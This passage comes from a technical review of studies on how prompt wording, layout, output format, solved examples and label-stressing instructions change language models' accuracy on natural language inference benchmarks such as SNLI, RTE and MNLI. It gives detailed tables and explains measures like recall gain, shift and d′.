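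An easier way to find doubtful decisions is to ask each question twice with different labels. Azizi and colleagues asked the larger Qwen2.5 each of their customer service questions with ordinary labels and again with A and B, then set aside the 20% of cases in which the two decisions differed. Accuracy on the rest was 93.6%, against 78.9% for all cases with the ordinary labels. They read the decisions from probabilities, but comparing written answers would work the same way. Someone still has to settle the doubtful cases, and the method misses any error the model makes with both sets of labels.

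## Instructions that stress one of the three answers

An instruction can push a model towards one label, as answer words can. The Fudan group's results for GPT-3.5 hinted at this, but the group did not publish how often the models gave each label. In an SNLI experiment from December 2025, revised in 2026, researchers told three models which answer to look for and compared how often they chose each label.

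### Four prompts that differ in one sentence

SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) each judged the same 500 pairs under four prompts. The published scores imply that 167 pairs were entailments, 166 were contradictions and 167 were neutral.

Every prompt named the task, gave the premise and hypothesis, listed the three labels with a one-line definition of each, and asked for a single label in a fixed format. A program then read the label from the model's text, and unreadable answers counted as wrong. The plain prompt told the model to determine if the hypothesis "is entailed by, contradicts, or is neutral with respect to the premise". The other prompts replaced that instruction with one of these:

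To stress the "support" answer, a prompt writer can instruct the model to focus on whether the premise provides enough support to make the hypothesis true. To stress "contradiction", the writer can instruct it to focus on whether the premise contains information that makes the hypothesis false, and to stress "left open", on whether the premise leaves the hypothesis underdetermined.

None of the three instructions contains a label word, so a model could not copy its answer from them. But they also omit the plain prompt's request to choose among three relations, leaving only the task name and the list of labels to indicate that the model must do so.

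### Three measures of movement

The first measure is the share of pairs whose label changes. Write ŷ₀ for a model's label under the plain prompt, ŷ_L for its label under the prompt that stresses label L, and y for the correct label. With N pairs,

changed share = (number of pairs where ŷ_L ≠ ŷ₀ for at least one L) ÷ N

This counts changes in any direction, including those that have nothing to do with the stressed label. The other two measures have a direction. Recall is the share of pairs with a given correct label that the model labels correctly, and the recall gain is

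recall gain = P(ŷ_L = L | y = L) − P(ŷ₀ = L | y = L)

The last measure, the shift, ignores whether the answers are correct:

shift = P(ŷ_L = L) − P(ŷ₀ = L)

A model that answered "neutral" to everything under the left-open prompt would have perfect recall for neutral, so the recall gain means little unless it is considered together with the shift.

### How far the models moved

SmolLM2 changed its label on 57.0% of the pairs, Mistral on 35.0% and Qwen3 on 24.4%. The table gives accuracy and recall as percentages.

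| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Entailment recall | Contradiction recall | Neutral recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | Plain | 47.6 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| | Support | 37.8 | 99.4 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| | Contradiction | 45.8 | 92.2 | 44.6 | 0.6 |
| | Left open | 42.2 | 66.5 | 7.2 | 52.7 |
| Mistral | Plain | 62.4 | 91.0 | 18.7 | 77.2 |
| | Support | 61.4 | 89.2 | 5.4 | 89.2 |
| | Contradiction | 71.0 | 89.8 | 45.2 | 77.8 |
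| | Left open | 52.0 | 58.1 | 1.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3 | Plain | 85.8 | 87.4 | 80.7 | 89.2 |
| | Support | 83.0 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 91.6 |
| | Contradiction | 86.4 | 77.8 | 97.0 | 84.4 |
| | Left open | 75.4 | 75.4 | 53.6 | 97.0 |

Recall for the stressed label rose in eight of the nine comparisons with the plain prompt, but accuracy mostly fell. The only clear improvement in accuracy was Mistral's under the contradiction prompt. Qwen3 gained 0.6 points under the same prompt, which amounts to three more correct answers on 500 pairs.

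Under the left-open prompt, Mistral's recall for neutral rose from 77.2% to 96.4%, but its overall accuracy fell from 62.4% to 52.0%. It labelled 161 neutral pairs correctly instead of 129, a gain of 32. Over the same test, its correct answers fell from 31 to 2 on contradictions and from 152 to 97 on entailments, a combined loss of 84.

The shift and the recall gain together show how many of the extra answers were correct. These are net numbers of pairs, calculated from the published figures:

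| Model | Stressed label | Change in answers giving that label | Change in correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | Entailment | +119 | +13 |
| | Contradiction | +67 | +26 |
| | Neutral | +133 | +51 |
| Mistral | Entailment | −23 | −3 |
| | Contradiction | +52 | +44 |
| | Neutral | +118 | +32 |
| Qwen3 | Entailment | +1 | +1 |
| | Contradiction | +40 | +27 |
| | Neutral | +81 | +13 |

Mistral benefited from the contradiction prompt because it had been giving that answer far too rarely. With the plain prompt, it missed 135 of the 166 contradictions. With the contradiction prompt, it gave that answer 52 more times, and 44 of those answers were right. SmolLM2 had missed only 14 entailments with the plain prompt. With the support prompt, it found 13 of them but also wrongly labelled 106 more pairs as entailment. Whether such an instruction raises accuracy therefore depends on which label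 the model gave too rarely before, and a prompt tuned on Mistral could easily make another model worse.

### Better judgement or a lower threshold

Mistral's higher accuracy under the contradiction prompt might suggest that it had become better at spotting contradictions. It could also have become readier to answer "contradiction" on the same evidence. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart:

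d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A hit is a contradiction that the model labels correctly, and a false alarm is an entailment or neutral pair that it labels a contradiction.

If every answer was readable, the published scores imply that Mistral gave roughly 32 "contradiction" answers with the plain prompt, 31 of them correct, and roughly 84 with the contradiction prompt, 75 of them correct. The hit rate rose from 18.7% to 45.2% and the false alarm rate from about 0.3% to 2.7%, so d′ was about 1.9 before and 1.8 after. The first d′ is a very weak estimate because it rests on one false alarm, but nothing in these figures suggests that Mistral became better at telling contradictions from other pairs. It had answered "contradiction" only when the evidence was nearly certain, and the new sentence lowered that threshold.

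Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found much the same with refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused, and had smaller and less consistent effects on how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt put refusing first than when it put answering first. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among them, but were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

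### When stressing entailment did not produce it

Mistral's recall for entailment fell from 91.0% to 89.2% under the support prompt. That is a difference of only three pairs, but Mistral also answered "entailment" 23 fewer times overall, and Qwen3 gave that answer only once more. The word "enough" may be responsible, because it sets a standard for the premise, and a model that applies it strictly will choose entailment less often.

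The support prompt also lowered recall for contradiction in both models and raised it for neutral. They may have treated the instruction as a yes-or-no question about support. A premise that contradicts the hypothesis doesn't support it, so they may have answered "neutral" without checking for a conflict. SmolLM2 instead answered "entailment" 119 more times, perhaps because the sentence ends in "true".

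A second experiment by the same researchers gives a little support to the idea about "enough". Models checked claims against sentences from Wikipedia, and the prompt told them to look for evidence that "could support the claim", which is a lower standard. Mistral recognised 81.4% of the supported claims, up from 70.7% with the plain prompt. This is only suggestive, because the task and the rest of the instruction also differed from those in the first experiment.

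In that experiment, SmolLM2 did not recognise a single refuted claim under any of the four prompts, even the one that told it to focus on refuting evidence. It shifted more than any other model on SNLI, but that doesn't mean that prompts can steer it reliably.

### Errors or obedience

The four sentences differ in meaning, so a changed answer is not necessarily a fault. A model that ignored them, as some models ignored misleading instructions, would change none of its answers, which is not ideal either.

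The changes are arguably errors because the task stayed the same. Every prompt defined the three labels identically, and "focus on" tells the reader where to look first without redefining them. Someone told to focus on what the premise leaves open should still answer "contradiction" if they find a plain conflict.

However, many SNLI pairs, like the one about the two sunken boats, conflict only if both sentences describe the same event. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and a man driving down a lonely road, which all five SNLI annotators marked as a contradiction. The instruction to focus on what is left open encourages the reader to imagine two separate events, which would make the pair neutral.

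People also disagree on such pairs. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues took 500 SNLI pairs from a collection in which 100 people had relabelled each pair without being told to assume a single situation. They judged that about 47% of the 500 had ambiguous reference, and the majority label was more often neutral on those pairs. They also argue that ambiguity makes people disagree more over contradiction and neutral, but their correlations between votes for the two labels don't support this. The correlation was −0.61 on ambiguous pairs and −0.23 on the others, and they interpret values closer to −1 as better agreement.

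If ambiguous reference caused the shift, the left-open prompt should make a model lose a larger share of its correct contradictions than of its correct entailments. This happened in all three models. Qwen3 lost a third of the contradictions it had got right with the plain prompt but only a seventh of the entailments, and Mistral lost 29 of 31 contradictions but about a third of its entailments. These results are consistent with models following the instruction, but also with models that were already weak at recognizing contradiction.

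The lost entailments are harder to justify. A strict reader could reject some of SNLI's looser entailments, such as the one about dogs in a field that might be indoors. But Mistral rejected 55 that it had accepted earlier, which seems like a lot for one sentence about focus to cause. SmolLM2's result under the contradiction prompt looks even less like careful reading, since it recognised only one of the 167 neutral pairs.

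The fixed definitions may also have had little effect on the models' answers. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, researchers swapped the definitions of the three labels in prompts for e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement with the dataset's labels and 0 is chance. A model that followed every swapped definition would have scored below zero, but GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, and Mistral-7B's from 0.51 to 0.48. By contrast, a sentence about what to focus on changed how often a model of the same name and size as Mistral-7B answered "neutral" by almost 24 percentage points.

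Giving people the same four prompts would help show how much change is reasonable. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) made the nearest comparison in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They gave people and five open models varied instructions for rating offensiveness and labelling emotions. Replacing the set of labels shifted the answers of both, while spelling mistakes and a reversed label order affected people less than models. People therefore respond to instructions too, but more selectively than models. However, neither task was NLI, and none of the instructions stressed one answer.

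### One wording for each meaning

The SNLI experiment used only one wording per condition, so we can't separate the effect of a sentence's meaning from the effect of its phrasing. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing groups of paraphrases. Without them, we can't tell how much of Mistral's 35.0% would have appeared if the plain instruction had merely been reworded. This problem affects the directional measures less than the changed share, because random changes would not raise eight of nine recalls. But the directional measures still can't show that another sentence about support would have had the same effect.

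Farajidizaji and Raina showed with conflicting instructions that wording can matter a great deal for models of this size. With the ordinary instruction, however, their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school science questions changed by only a fraction of a point across three phrasings. Exact wording seems to matter much more when an instruction conflicts with the usual task, so the single phrasings in the SNLI experiment may have been unusually strong or weak.

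All three models in the SNLI experiment are also small and open. In a 2026 evaluation of six models on Farsi NLI with eight prompt variations, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o were more stable and more accurate than the open models. Neutral was the least stable label for all six. Those prompts did not stress one answer, so the effect of such an instruction on a current frontier model's NLI answers remains unmeasured.

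## Grammar, layout, examples and reasoning steps in the prompt

Most choices in writing a prompt don't change the request, though telling a model which answer to look for does so slightly. These choices include whether to write "please", whether to put a colon or a line break after the word "Premise", whether to show solved examples, and whether to ask for the answer in JSON. None of them should affect whether one sentence follows from another.

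### Six features, switched on and off

In a 2024 experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo, researchers in Taiwan tested such choices one at a time. They collected prompts from papers on NLI, paraphrase judgement and question answering, and described the differences between them with six yes-or-no features:

- polite words, such as "please"
- a verb for the action required, such as "select" or "compare"
- the skills that the task needs, such as commonsense knowledge
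- a list of the permitted answers
- the form of the answer, such as a single word
- the test item written into the question itself instead of below it

Each task had one base prompt with empty slots, and a program filled the slots for whichever features were turned on. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,000 development items per dataset. MRPC and QQP are paraphrase datasets, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions.

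| Feature switched on | SNLI | MRPC | QQP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 54 | 72 | 45 |
| Polite words | 19 | 51 | 71 | 43 |
| Action verb | 44 | 63 | 60 | 61 |
| Permitted answers | 43 | 56 | 37 | 49 |
| Form of the answer | 49 | 52 | 64 | 60 |
| Skills needed | 11 | 60 | 49 | 38 |
| Item inside the question | 38 | 62 | 69 | 46 |

On SNLI, specifying the form of the answer helped most. Polite wording lowered the score by 20 points and the list of skills lowered it by 28. These drops probably don't reflect a poorer understanding of entailment, since random guessing would score about 33%. A score of 11% more likely means that gpt-3.5-turbo often replied in a way that the scoring program could not match to a label. The program first removed stray punctuation and surplus words from the replies, and scores dropped considerably when the researchers skipped this step. In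 a hand check of 100 errors per dataset, about 9% were unusable answers, but there is no separate figure for the polite prompt. Polite wording lowered scores on the other datasets by only one to three points, which also suggests that something went wrong with the SNLI replies in particular.

Six features allow 64 combinations, so the group used a greedy search to avoid testing them all. The search starts with no features, repeatedly adds the one that raises accuracy most, and stops when no addition helps. For SNLI, it selected an action verb, the form of the answer, and the item inside the question. On 1,000 fresh test items, this prompt scored 61%, against 46% for the better of two feature combinations from earlier papers.

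The effects of individual features are not additive. Putting the item inside the question lowered accuracy by one point on its own, yet the best combination includes it. Listing the permitted answers raised accuracy by four points on its own, yet the best combination omits it. The published combination that scored 46% also included the list of skills, so part of the 15-point gain may come from dropping that list. The other features in the published combination seem to have offset most of the harm the list of skills does on its own. Two of those features were the permitted answers and the form of the answer, which again suggests that the list mainly made the replies harder to read.

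Each feature also had only one wording per task. A different list of skills might have done less harm, or none.

### Mood, tense and synonyms

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, varied the grammar of an instruction while trying to keep its meaning. They wrote 550 prompts for three tasks, grouped in parallel sets that differ in one property at a time. One of their film review prompts is the question "Do you find this movie review positive?" The statement version is "You find this movie review positive." and the command version begins "Tell me if". Other sets change the tense, use the passive, add a verb such as "might" or "must", or replace a word with a synonym.

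Their NLI datasets were RTE and CB. They scored and ranked the answers "yes" and "no", plus "maybe" for CB, and gave the models no solved examples. Of the five models they tested, the 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML did best on both datasets. OPT-IML is an instruction-tuned version of Meta's OPT, and its tuning data contained no entailment tasks. The table shows this model's lowest and highest average accuracy within each property.

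| Property | RTE, lowest | RTE, highest | CB, lowest | CB, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 68.0 (statement) | 70.2 (command) | 75.5 (question) | 80.1 (command) |
| Voice | 69.2 (passive) | 69.5 (active) | 68.6 (passive) | 70.8 (active) |
| Tense | 70.7 (past) | 71.8 (present) | 71.6 (future) | 74.2 (present) |
| Modal verb | 70.6 ("must") | 72.2 ("might") | 70.5 ("must") | 74.9 ("would") |
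| Synonym | 74.3 ("assertion") | 74.4 ("claim") | 78.2 ("assertion") | 78.8 ("claim") |
| Synonym | 69.9 ("implication") | 70.2 ("entailment") | 75.0 ("implication") | 75.2 ("entailment") |

These differences are small, but each figure is an average over a set of prompts and doesn't show how much results vary within the set. The sets use different base sentences, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

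Some of the changes alter the meaning. "Must you find this movie review positive?" is an odd question, and a careful reader could answer it differently from "Might you find this movie review positive?" OPT-IML's accuracy on RTE differed by only 1.6 points between the two verbs, though accuracy can stay similar even when individual answers change.

With no instruction, the same model scored 79.2% on CB, higher than with most of the instructions, but 41.2% on RTE, which is below chance.

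Leidinger and colleagues wanted to know whether models do best with plain, common language, which they have seen most often in training. For NLI the answer is mostly no. The present tense did come first or nearly first on CB for all five models, but not on RTE. More frequent synonyms tended to go with higher accuracy in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, yet none of these correlations was statistically significant. (The published correlations for word ambiguity on RTE and CB are identical to those for word frequency, to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

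The study also tested perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. On CB, three of the five models did better with higher-perplexity prompts, with rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.46. For the untuned 30-billion-parameter OPT, the correlation was −0.59. LLaMA and the small OPT were more accurate with shorter prompts on both datasets, but on CB the large OPT-IML did better with longer ones.

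Leidinger and colleagues found that the biggest effect of a synonym on NLI was on CB, where LLaMA averaged 42.4% with "entailment" and 54.4% with "implication". The gap was less than five points for each of the other four models, and almost zero for OPT-IML 30B, so the LLaMA result is not a strong reason to avoid the technical term.

### Layouts with the same meaning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the words of the prompt alone and changed only the layout. Their program, FormatSpread, treats a layout as a row of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Premise", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text:

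field = casing(descriptor) + separator + text

format = field₁ + spacing + field₂ + spacing + field₃

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. They may differ in capital letters, in separators, in the spaces or line breaks between fields, and in how they number a list (1, A, I and so on). By this definition, the following two are equivalent:

> Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
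>
> Hypothesis: Some puppies are running to catch a stick.
>
> Answer:

> PREMISE - Two dogs are running through a field. , HYPOTHESIS - Some puppies are running to catch a stick. , ANSWER -

Changing "Premise" to "Text" would break the equivalence, because even a close synonym could shift the meaning. Other rules exclude some unnatural combinations, such as a line break inside a field when no line breaks separate the fields. The solved examples and their order stay the same, and the instruction changes only where it must match the numbering of the options.

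Sclar and colleagues measure sensitivity by the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Computing it exactly for 320 formats and 1,000 test items would require 320,000 model answers for a single task. They therefore set a limit, for instance 40,000 answers, and use half to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

The search method is called Thompson sampling. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy:

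accuracy of a format ~ Beta(α + right answers so far, β + wrong answers so far)

The program starts every format with the same α and β, chosen so that the distribution centres on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, it draws one random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Suppose the original format scored 60%. With the study's settings, every format then starts at Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 60%. If one format gets 8 of its first 20 items right, its distribution becomes Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of 48%. That format will then rarely have the highest draw, so the program will rarely test it again. To find the worst format, the program follows the same procedure but picks the lowest draw, and it reuses all the earlier results.

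With 51,200 answers per task, this method's estimate came within one point of the true spread on average, while dividing the answers evenly among the formats came within four. Sclar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a simpler method, changing one detail at a time and keeping whatever helps, would work. They built chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and accuracy steadily rose or fell in about a third of them, about as often as it would in a random order.

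The best-known result is a 76-point gap between two equivalent formats for LLaMA-2-13B, but the typical gap was much smaller. With ten formats per task, the median spread across the open models was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats with one solved example in the prompt found a median spread of 6.4 points over 53 tasks, with a mean of 11.0 and a maximum of 56.2.

The 320-format search also found a larger gap than the well-known one. On a story task with two options, LLaMA-2-70B scored 92% with one layout and 4% with another. A model that no longer understood the task would score about 50%. A score of 4% means it chose the wrong option almost every time, so it could still tell the options apart, but the layout had apparently changed which one it treated as the answer.

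Three of the 53 tasks are NLI. They come from SNLI, ANLI and SICK, an older NLI dataset.

| Dataset | LLaMA-2-70B, best | worst | GPT-3.5, best | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 66 | 35 | 29 | 16 |
| ANLI | 52 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| SICK | 64 | 35 | 66 | 54 |

Changing only the layout could raise LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on SNLI from about chance level to two-thirds. In another SNLI example, numbering the two sentences A and B instead of I and II raised an open model's accuracy from 36.0% to 61.4%. GPT-3.5's spreads in accuracy were less than half as large as LLaMA's, but its SNLI scores are suspiciously low, with even the best below chance. Its answers counted only if they began with the exact expected text, so this strict matching may explain the low scores and part of the spread.

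No prompt format is good for all models. If one model does worse with format A than with format B, a second model also does worse with A in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Comparing models on a single format can therefore be misleading. When Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, a lead of at least two points under one format became a deficit of at least two points under another 14% of the time.

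### JSON, lists, greetings and spaces

People often ask for answers in JSON, a Python list or another data format so that a program can read thousands of them. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested how such requests affect ChatGPT's answers on 11 tasks with 1,000 items each. The figures here are from the January 2024 version of the study, which used the November 2023 release of gpt-3.5-turbo.

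The NLI task is GLUE Diagnostic, a set of premise-hypothesis pairs. The prompt asked which of "contradiction", "entailment" and "neutral" describes a given text, and then gave the two sentences. It did not explain that the task was to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, which may be one reason accuracy never reached 50% in the table below.

| Requested format | Accuracy | Labels that differ from the first row, out of 1,000 |
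|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | – |
| Python list | 47 | 316 |
| JSON | 48 | 328 |
| JSON, enforced by OpenAI's interface | 48 | 345 |
| YAML | 44 | 434 |
| XML | 39 | 514 |
| CSV | 39 | 620 |

Asking for a Python list lowered accuracy by two points but changed almost a third of the labels. Only about 20 more pairs went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the other changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another. With CSV, a plain format that separates values with commas, the new labels differed from the old ones almost as much as random labels would. Two sets of labels chosen at random from three options would differ on about 667 pairs. Some of the differences with CSV and XML could be unreadable replies, which the study does not count separately for each task.

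With the Python list, JSON, YAML and XML formats, more labels changed on NLI than on any of the other ten tasks. With the Python list, for example, only 46 labels changed in a test of whether film reviews were positive.

Salinas and Morstatter also made trivial edits to the version that asked for a Python list:

| Edit | Accuracy | Labels that differ from the unedited version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | – |
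| Space at the end | 45 | 78 |
| Space at the start | 46 | 99 |
| "Thank you." after the instruction | 46 | 104 |
| "Hello." at the start | 49 | 155 |
| "Howdy!" at the start | 46 | 161 |
| Question turned into a command | 48 | 148 |
| Promise of a $1 tip | 47 | 154 |
| Promise of a $1,000 tip | 48 | 155 |

Adding a greeting changed about as many labels as rewriting the question as a command. Saying there would be no tip changed 130 labels but left accuracy at 47%, so promising money did not help.

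These counts need to be compared with the number of labels that change when the same prompt is run twice, which the January version does not give. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, but OpenAI's models could still give slightly different outputs for identical prompts. If 50 labels changed between identical runs, noise would explain most of the effect of a final space, but not the effect of "Howdy!".

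Salinas and Morstatter found that disagreement among people only weakly predicted which of ChatGPT's answers changed when the prompt was edited. For trivial edits, the correlation was 0.12. Their task was judging whether comments are toxic, and at least 100 people had labelled each comment. The result may not hold for NLI, where people often disagree for a specific reason, such as whether two sentences describe the same event.

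### Solved examples and step-by-step answers

In *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) compared several prompting strategies on the 31 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Their basic MNLI prompt gave the premise and told the model to "determine if the following statement is entailed or contradicted or neutral". They had asked ChatGPT to suggest five prompts for each task, and used one because a preliminary test on film reviews showed only slight differences between them.

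They added one or five solved examples. For chain-of-thought prompting, they either told the model to answer "step by step" or supplied examples with the reasoning written out. They sampled only 25 pairs per label, or 75 for each half of MNLI and 50 for RTE, but repeated the RTE test on the full validation set. The combined MNLI column here is calculated from the two halves.

| Strategy | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | MNLI combined | RTE sample | RTE full |
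|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 89.3 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| 1 example | 80.0 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| 5 examples | 82.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| "Step by step", no examples | 86.7 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 85.9 |
| 1 example with reasoning | 85.3 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 92.0 | 87.0 |
| 5 examples with reasoning | 85.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 89.9 |

Results from the small samples can mislead. Adding one example to the prompt lowered accuracy on RTE by eight points in a sample of 50 pairs, a difference of four pairs, but by only one pair on the full set. On MNLI, asking for reasoning steps lowered accuracy on the matched half and raised it on the mismatched half. Across both halves, the net gain was four pairs out of 150, which could easily be chance.

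The full RTE results are more convincing. Compared with the plain prompt, five examples with reasoning led to about 17 more correct answers on the 277 pairs, while five ordinary examples led to only about two more. The reasoning in the examples therefore seems to have helped, not just the examples themselves. The instruction to go step by step led to about six more correct answers, too few to be sure that it helped.

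It is less clear whether ChatGPT reached the better answers by reasoning. The sample prompts that Zhong and colleagues print for judging grammar and film reviews end with some version of "The answer is:", even in the step-by-step conditions. This ending encourages the model to give its answer first. If the NLI prompts ended the same way, the examples may have helped by showing ChatGPT what to pay attention to, without any reasoning about the new pair.

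A model's explanations could also be bad. In an RTE-style case described by Zhong and colleagues, ChatGPT wrongly answered "entailment" and explained that Jane had given Joan candy because Jane was hungry.

The Taiwanese group also added examples to its best SNLI prompt. One random example lowered accuracy from 61% to 57%, and two raised it to 64%. Across five different sets of examples, the standard deviation was three points with one example and one point with two. Zhong and colleagues also found that using a single example is risky, but Chen and colleagues found that one example usually helped text-davinci-003.

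ChatGPT's 89% on matched MNLI without examples is also 20 points higher than gpt-3.5-turbo's average with the three Fudan prompts. The 89% comes from 75 pairs, so the true figure might be as low as 80%, which would still leave a gap of 11 points. The prompts and model versions differ, and the way answers were interpreted may differ too, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the prompt.

Newer models, such as the Qwen3.5 family tested with conflicting instructions, have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, so they can get intermediate steps without asking for them in the prompt. The gains that Zhong and colleagues measured from such prompts in early 2023 may not carry over to a model that already produces these steps.

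### The changes in order of size

Most of these NLI experiments used some version of ChatGPT, which allows a rough ranking. The changes are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Change to the prompt | Dataset | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a list of skills to a bare prompt | SNLI | −28 |
| Adding "please" to a bare prompt | SNLI | −20 |
| Best combination of features instead of a published one | SNLI | +15 |
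| Layout, best against worst of 320 | SNLI, SICK, ANLI | 13, 12 and 3 |
| Requested data format, best against worst of seven | GLUE Diagnostic | 10 |
| Adding the form of the answer to a bare prompt | SNLI | +10 |
| Five examples with reasoning | RTE | +6 |
| One or two ordinary examples | SNLI | −4 and +3 |
| Asking for steps | RTE | +2 |
| A greeting, thanks or an extra space | GLUE Diagnostic | −2 to +2 |

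Grammar is missing from the ranking because Leidinger and colleagues did not test ChatGPT. For OPT-IML 30B, no single grammatical property changed the average by more than 2.3 points on RTE or 4.6 on CB, which would put grammar in the lower half of the ranking. Rephrasing the question as a command raised ChatGPT's score on GLUE Diagnostic by one point, so grammar seems to belong low in the ranking for that model too.

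Unreadable replies probably account for most of the effect in the top two rows. In the layout row, the gap between the best and worst of 320 formats is a poor guide to the difference between two ordinary ones. If the formats' scores followed a normal distribution, the range of 320 scores would be about 5.8 standard deviations, while two formats picked at random would differ by about 1.1. A range of 13 points would then correspond to an ordinary difference of about 2.5 points, and LLaMA-2-70B's range of 31 points on SNLI to one of about six. For ChatGPT, picking a reasonable layout without thinking about it is probably less risky than asking for the answer in CSV.

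Most of the larger effects come from changes that affect how the model should reply, while most of the smaller ones come from changes to wording or politeness that don't affect the reply's form.

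## Instructions phrased differently from those used in training

Instruction tuning might teach a model particular phrasings along with the tasks. If so, rephrasing a familiar task should lower accuracy, even if the new wording is just as clear to a person. Chen and colleagues' conjecture about training labels is a narrower version of this idea.

Testing how a model handles unfamiliar instructions requires knowing which phrasings it saw in training. OpenAI has not published the instructions it used to train GPT-3.5, so outsiders can't tell which phrasings are new to the model. They can do so for open models whose developers released the tuning data.

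### Familiar and new instructions

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) tested T0++, two sizes of Flan-T5, and two sizes of Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Thirty-six graduate students in natural language processing wrote 319 instructions for 75 tasks. Of these tasks, 57 are the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 18 come from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks.

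The main comparison used 20 new instructions for MMLU as a whole and 10 for each of 14 BIG-bench tasks. Sun and colleagues took the familiar instructions from each model's tuning data, choosing wordings general enough to reuse, such as "Pick one category for the following text." They rank-scored the answers and gave the models no solved examples. The table shows mean accuracy and the standard deviation across instructions.

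| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 ± 1.7 | 54.2 ± 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 ± 2.1 | 59.2 ± 5.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 ± 2.3 | 49.8 ± 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 38.5 ± 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 ± 2.3 | 43.9 ± 4.9 | 5.2 |

(The paper gives the last deviation as 14.0, but its other overall deviations are averages over four groups of tasks, and that average is 4.9 here.)

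Accuracy is 3.8 points lower on average with the new instructions than with the familiar ones, although the paper's text gives the drop as "over five points". Accuracy also varied more across the new instructions, about twice as much or more for every model except T0++.

A few tasks account for most of the loss in some models. The overall score gives equal weight to MMLU and three groups of BIG-bench tasks, one of which contains only two tasks. Vitamin C, a fact-checking task in that group, accounts for about 4 of the 5.6 points that the smaller Alpaca lost, and for nearly as many points in the larger Alpaca. For T0++, a task about explaining pronouns accounts for 2.4 of the 2.8 points lost. T0++ scored 99.6% on that task with familiar instructions, while no other model exceeded 77%, so something other than phrasing may have contributed to its loss. On MMLU, no model lost more than 2.2 points.

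The familiar instructions are generic, while the students wrote theirs for particular tasks and could ask for either a letter or the full text of an answer. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from the layout or the answer words rather than from unfamiliarity.

### The tasks closest to entailment

Vitamin C is nearly an NLI task, since the model must decide whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither.

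| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 51.4 | 18.1 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 54.9 | 23.6 |

The new instructions did not lower the scores of three of the models, but they lowered those of both Alpaca models by more than 30 points. The Alpaca models then scored well below chance, which suggests a strong label bias. Training on many classification tasks, each worded in several ways, may have made Flan-T5 and T0++ less sensitive to the new wording.

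A smaller Flan-T5, with 780 million parameters, also did worse with instructions it hadn't seen in training. Its score fell by 36 points in the detailed results, but a published average implies a drop of only 16, so one figure is probably a misprint. When the prompt included one solved example, the model scored 73% with both familiar and new instructions.

Sun and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with six kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench tasks. One of the tasks, epistemic reasoning, asks whether a sentence about people's beliefs entails another.

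| Instruction | All seven tasks | Epistemic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, from the most similar training task | 60.5 | 62.8 |
| Familiar, from an unsuitable task | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| New, by the students | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| New, by the task's designer | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Familiar and similar, but with "not" added | 30.0 | 65.5 |
| Nonsense | 39.3 | 49.5 |

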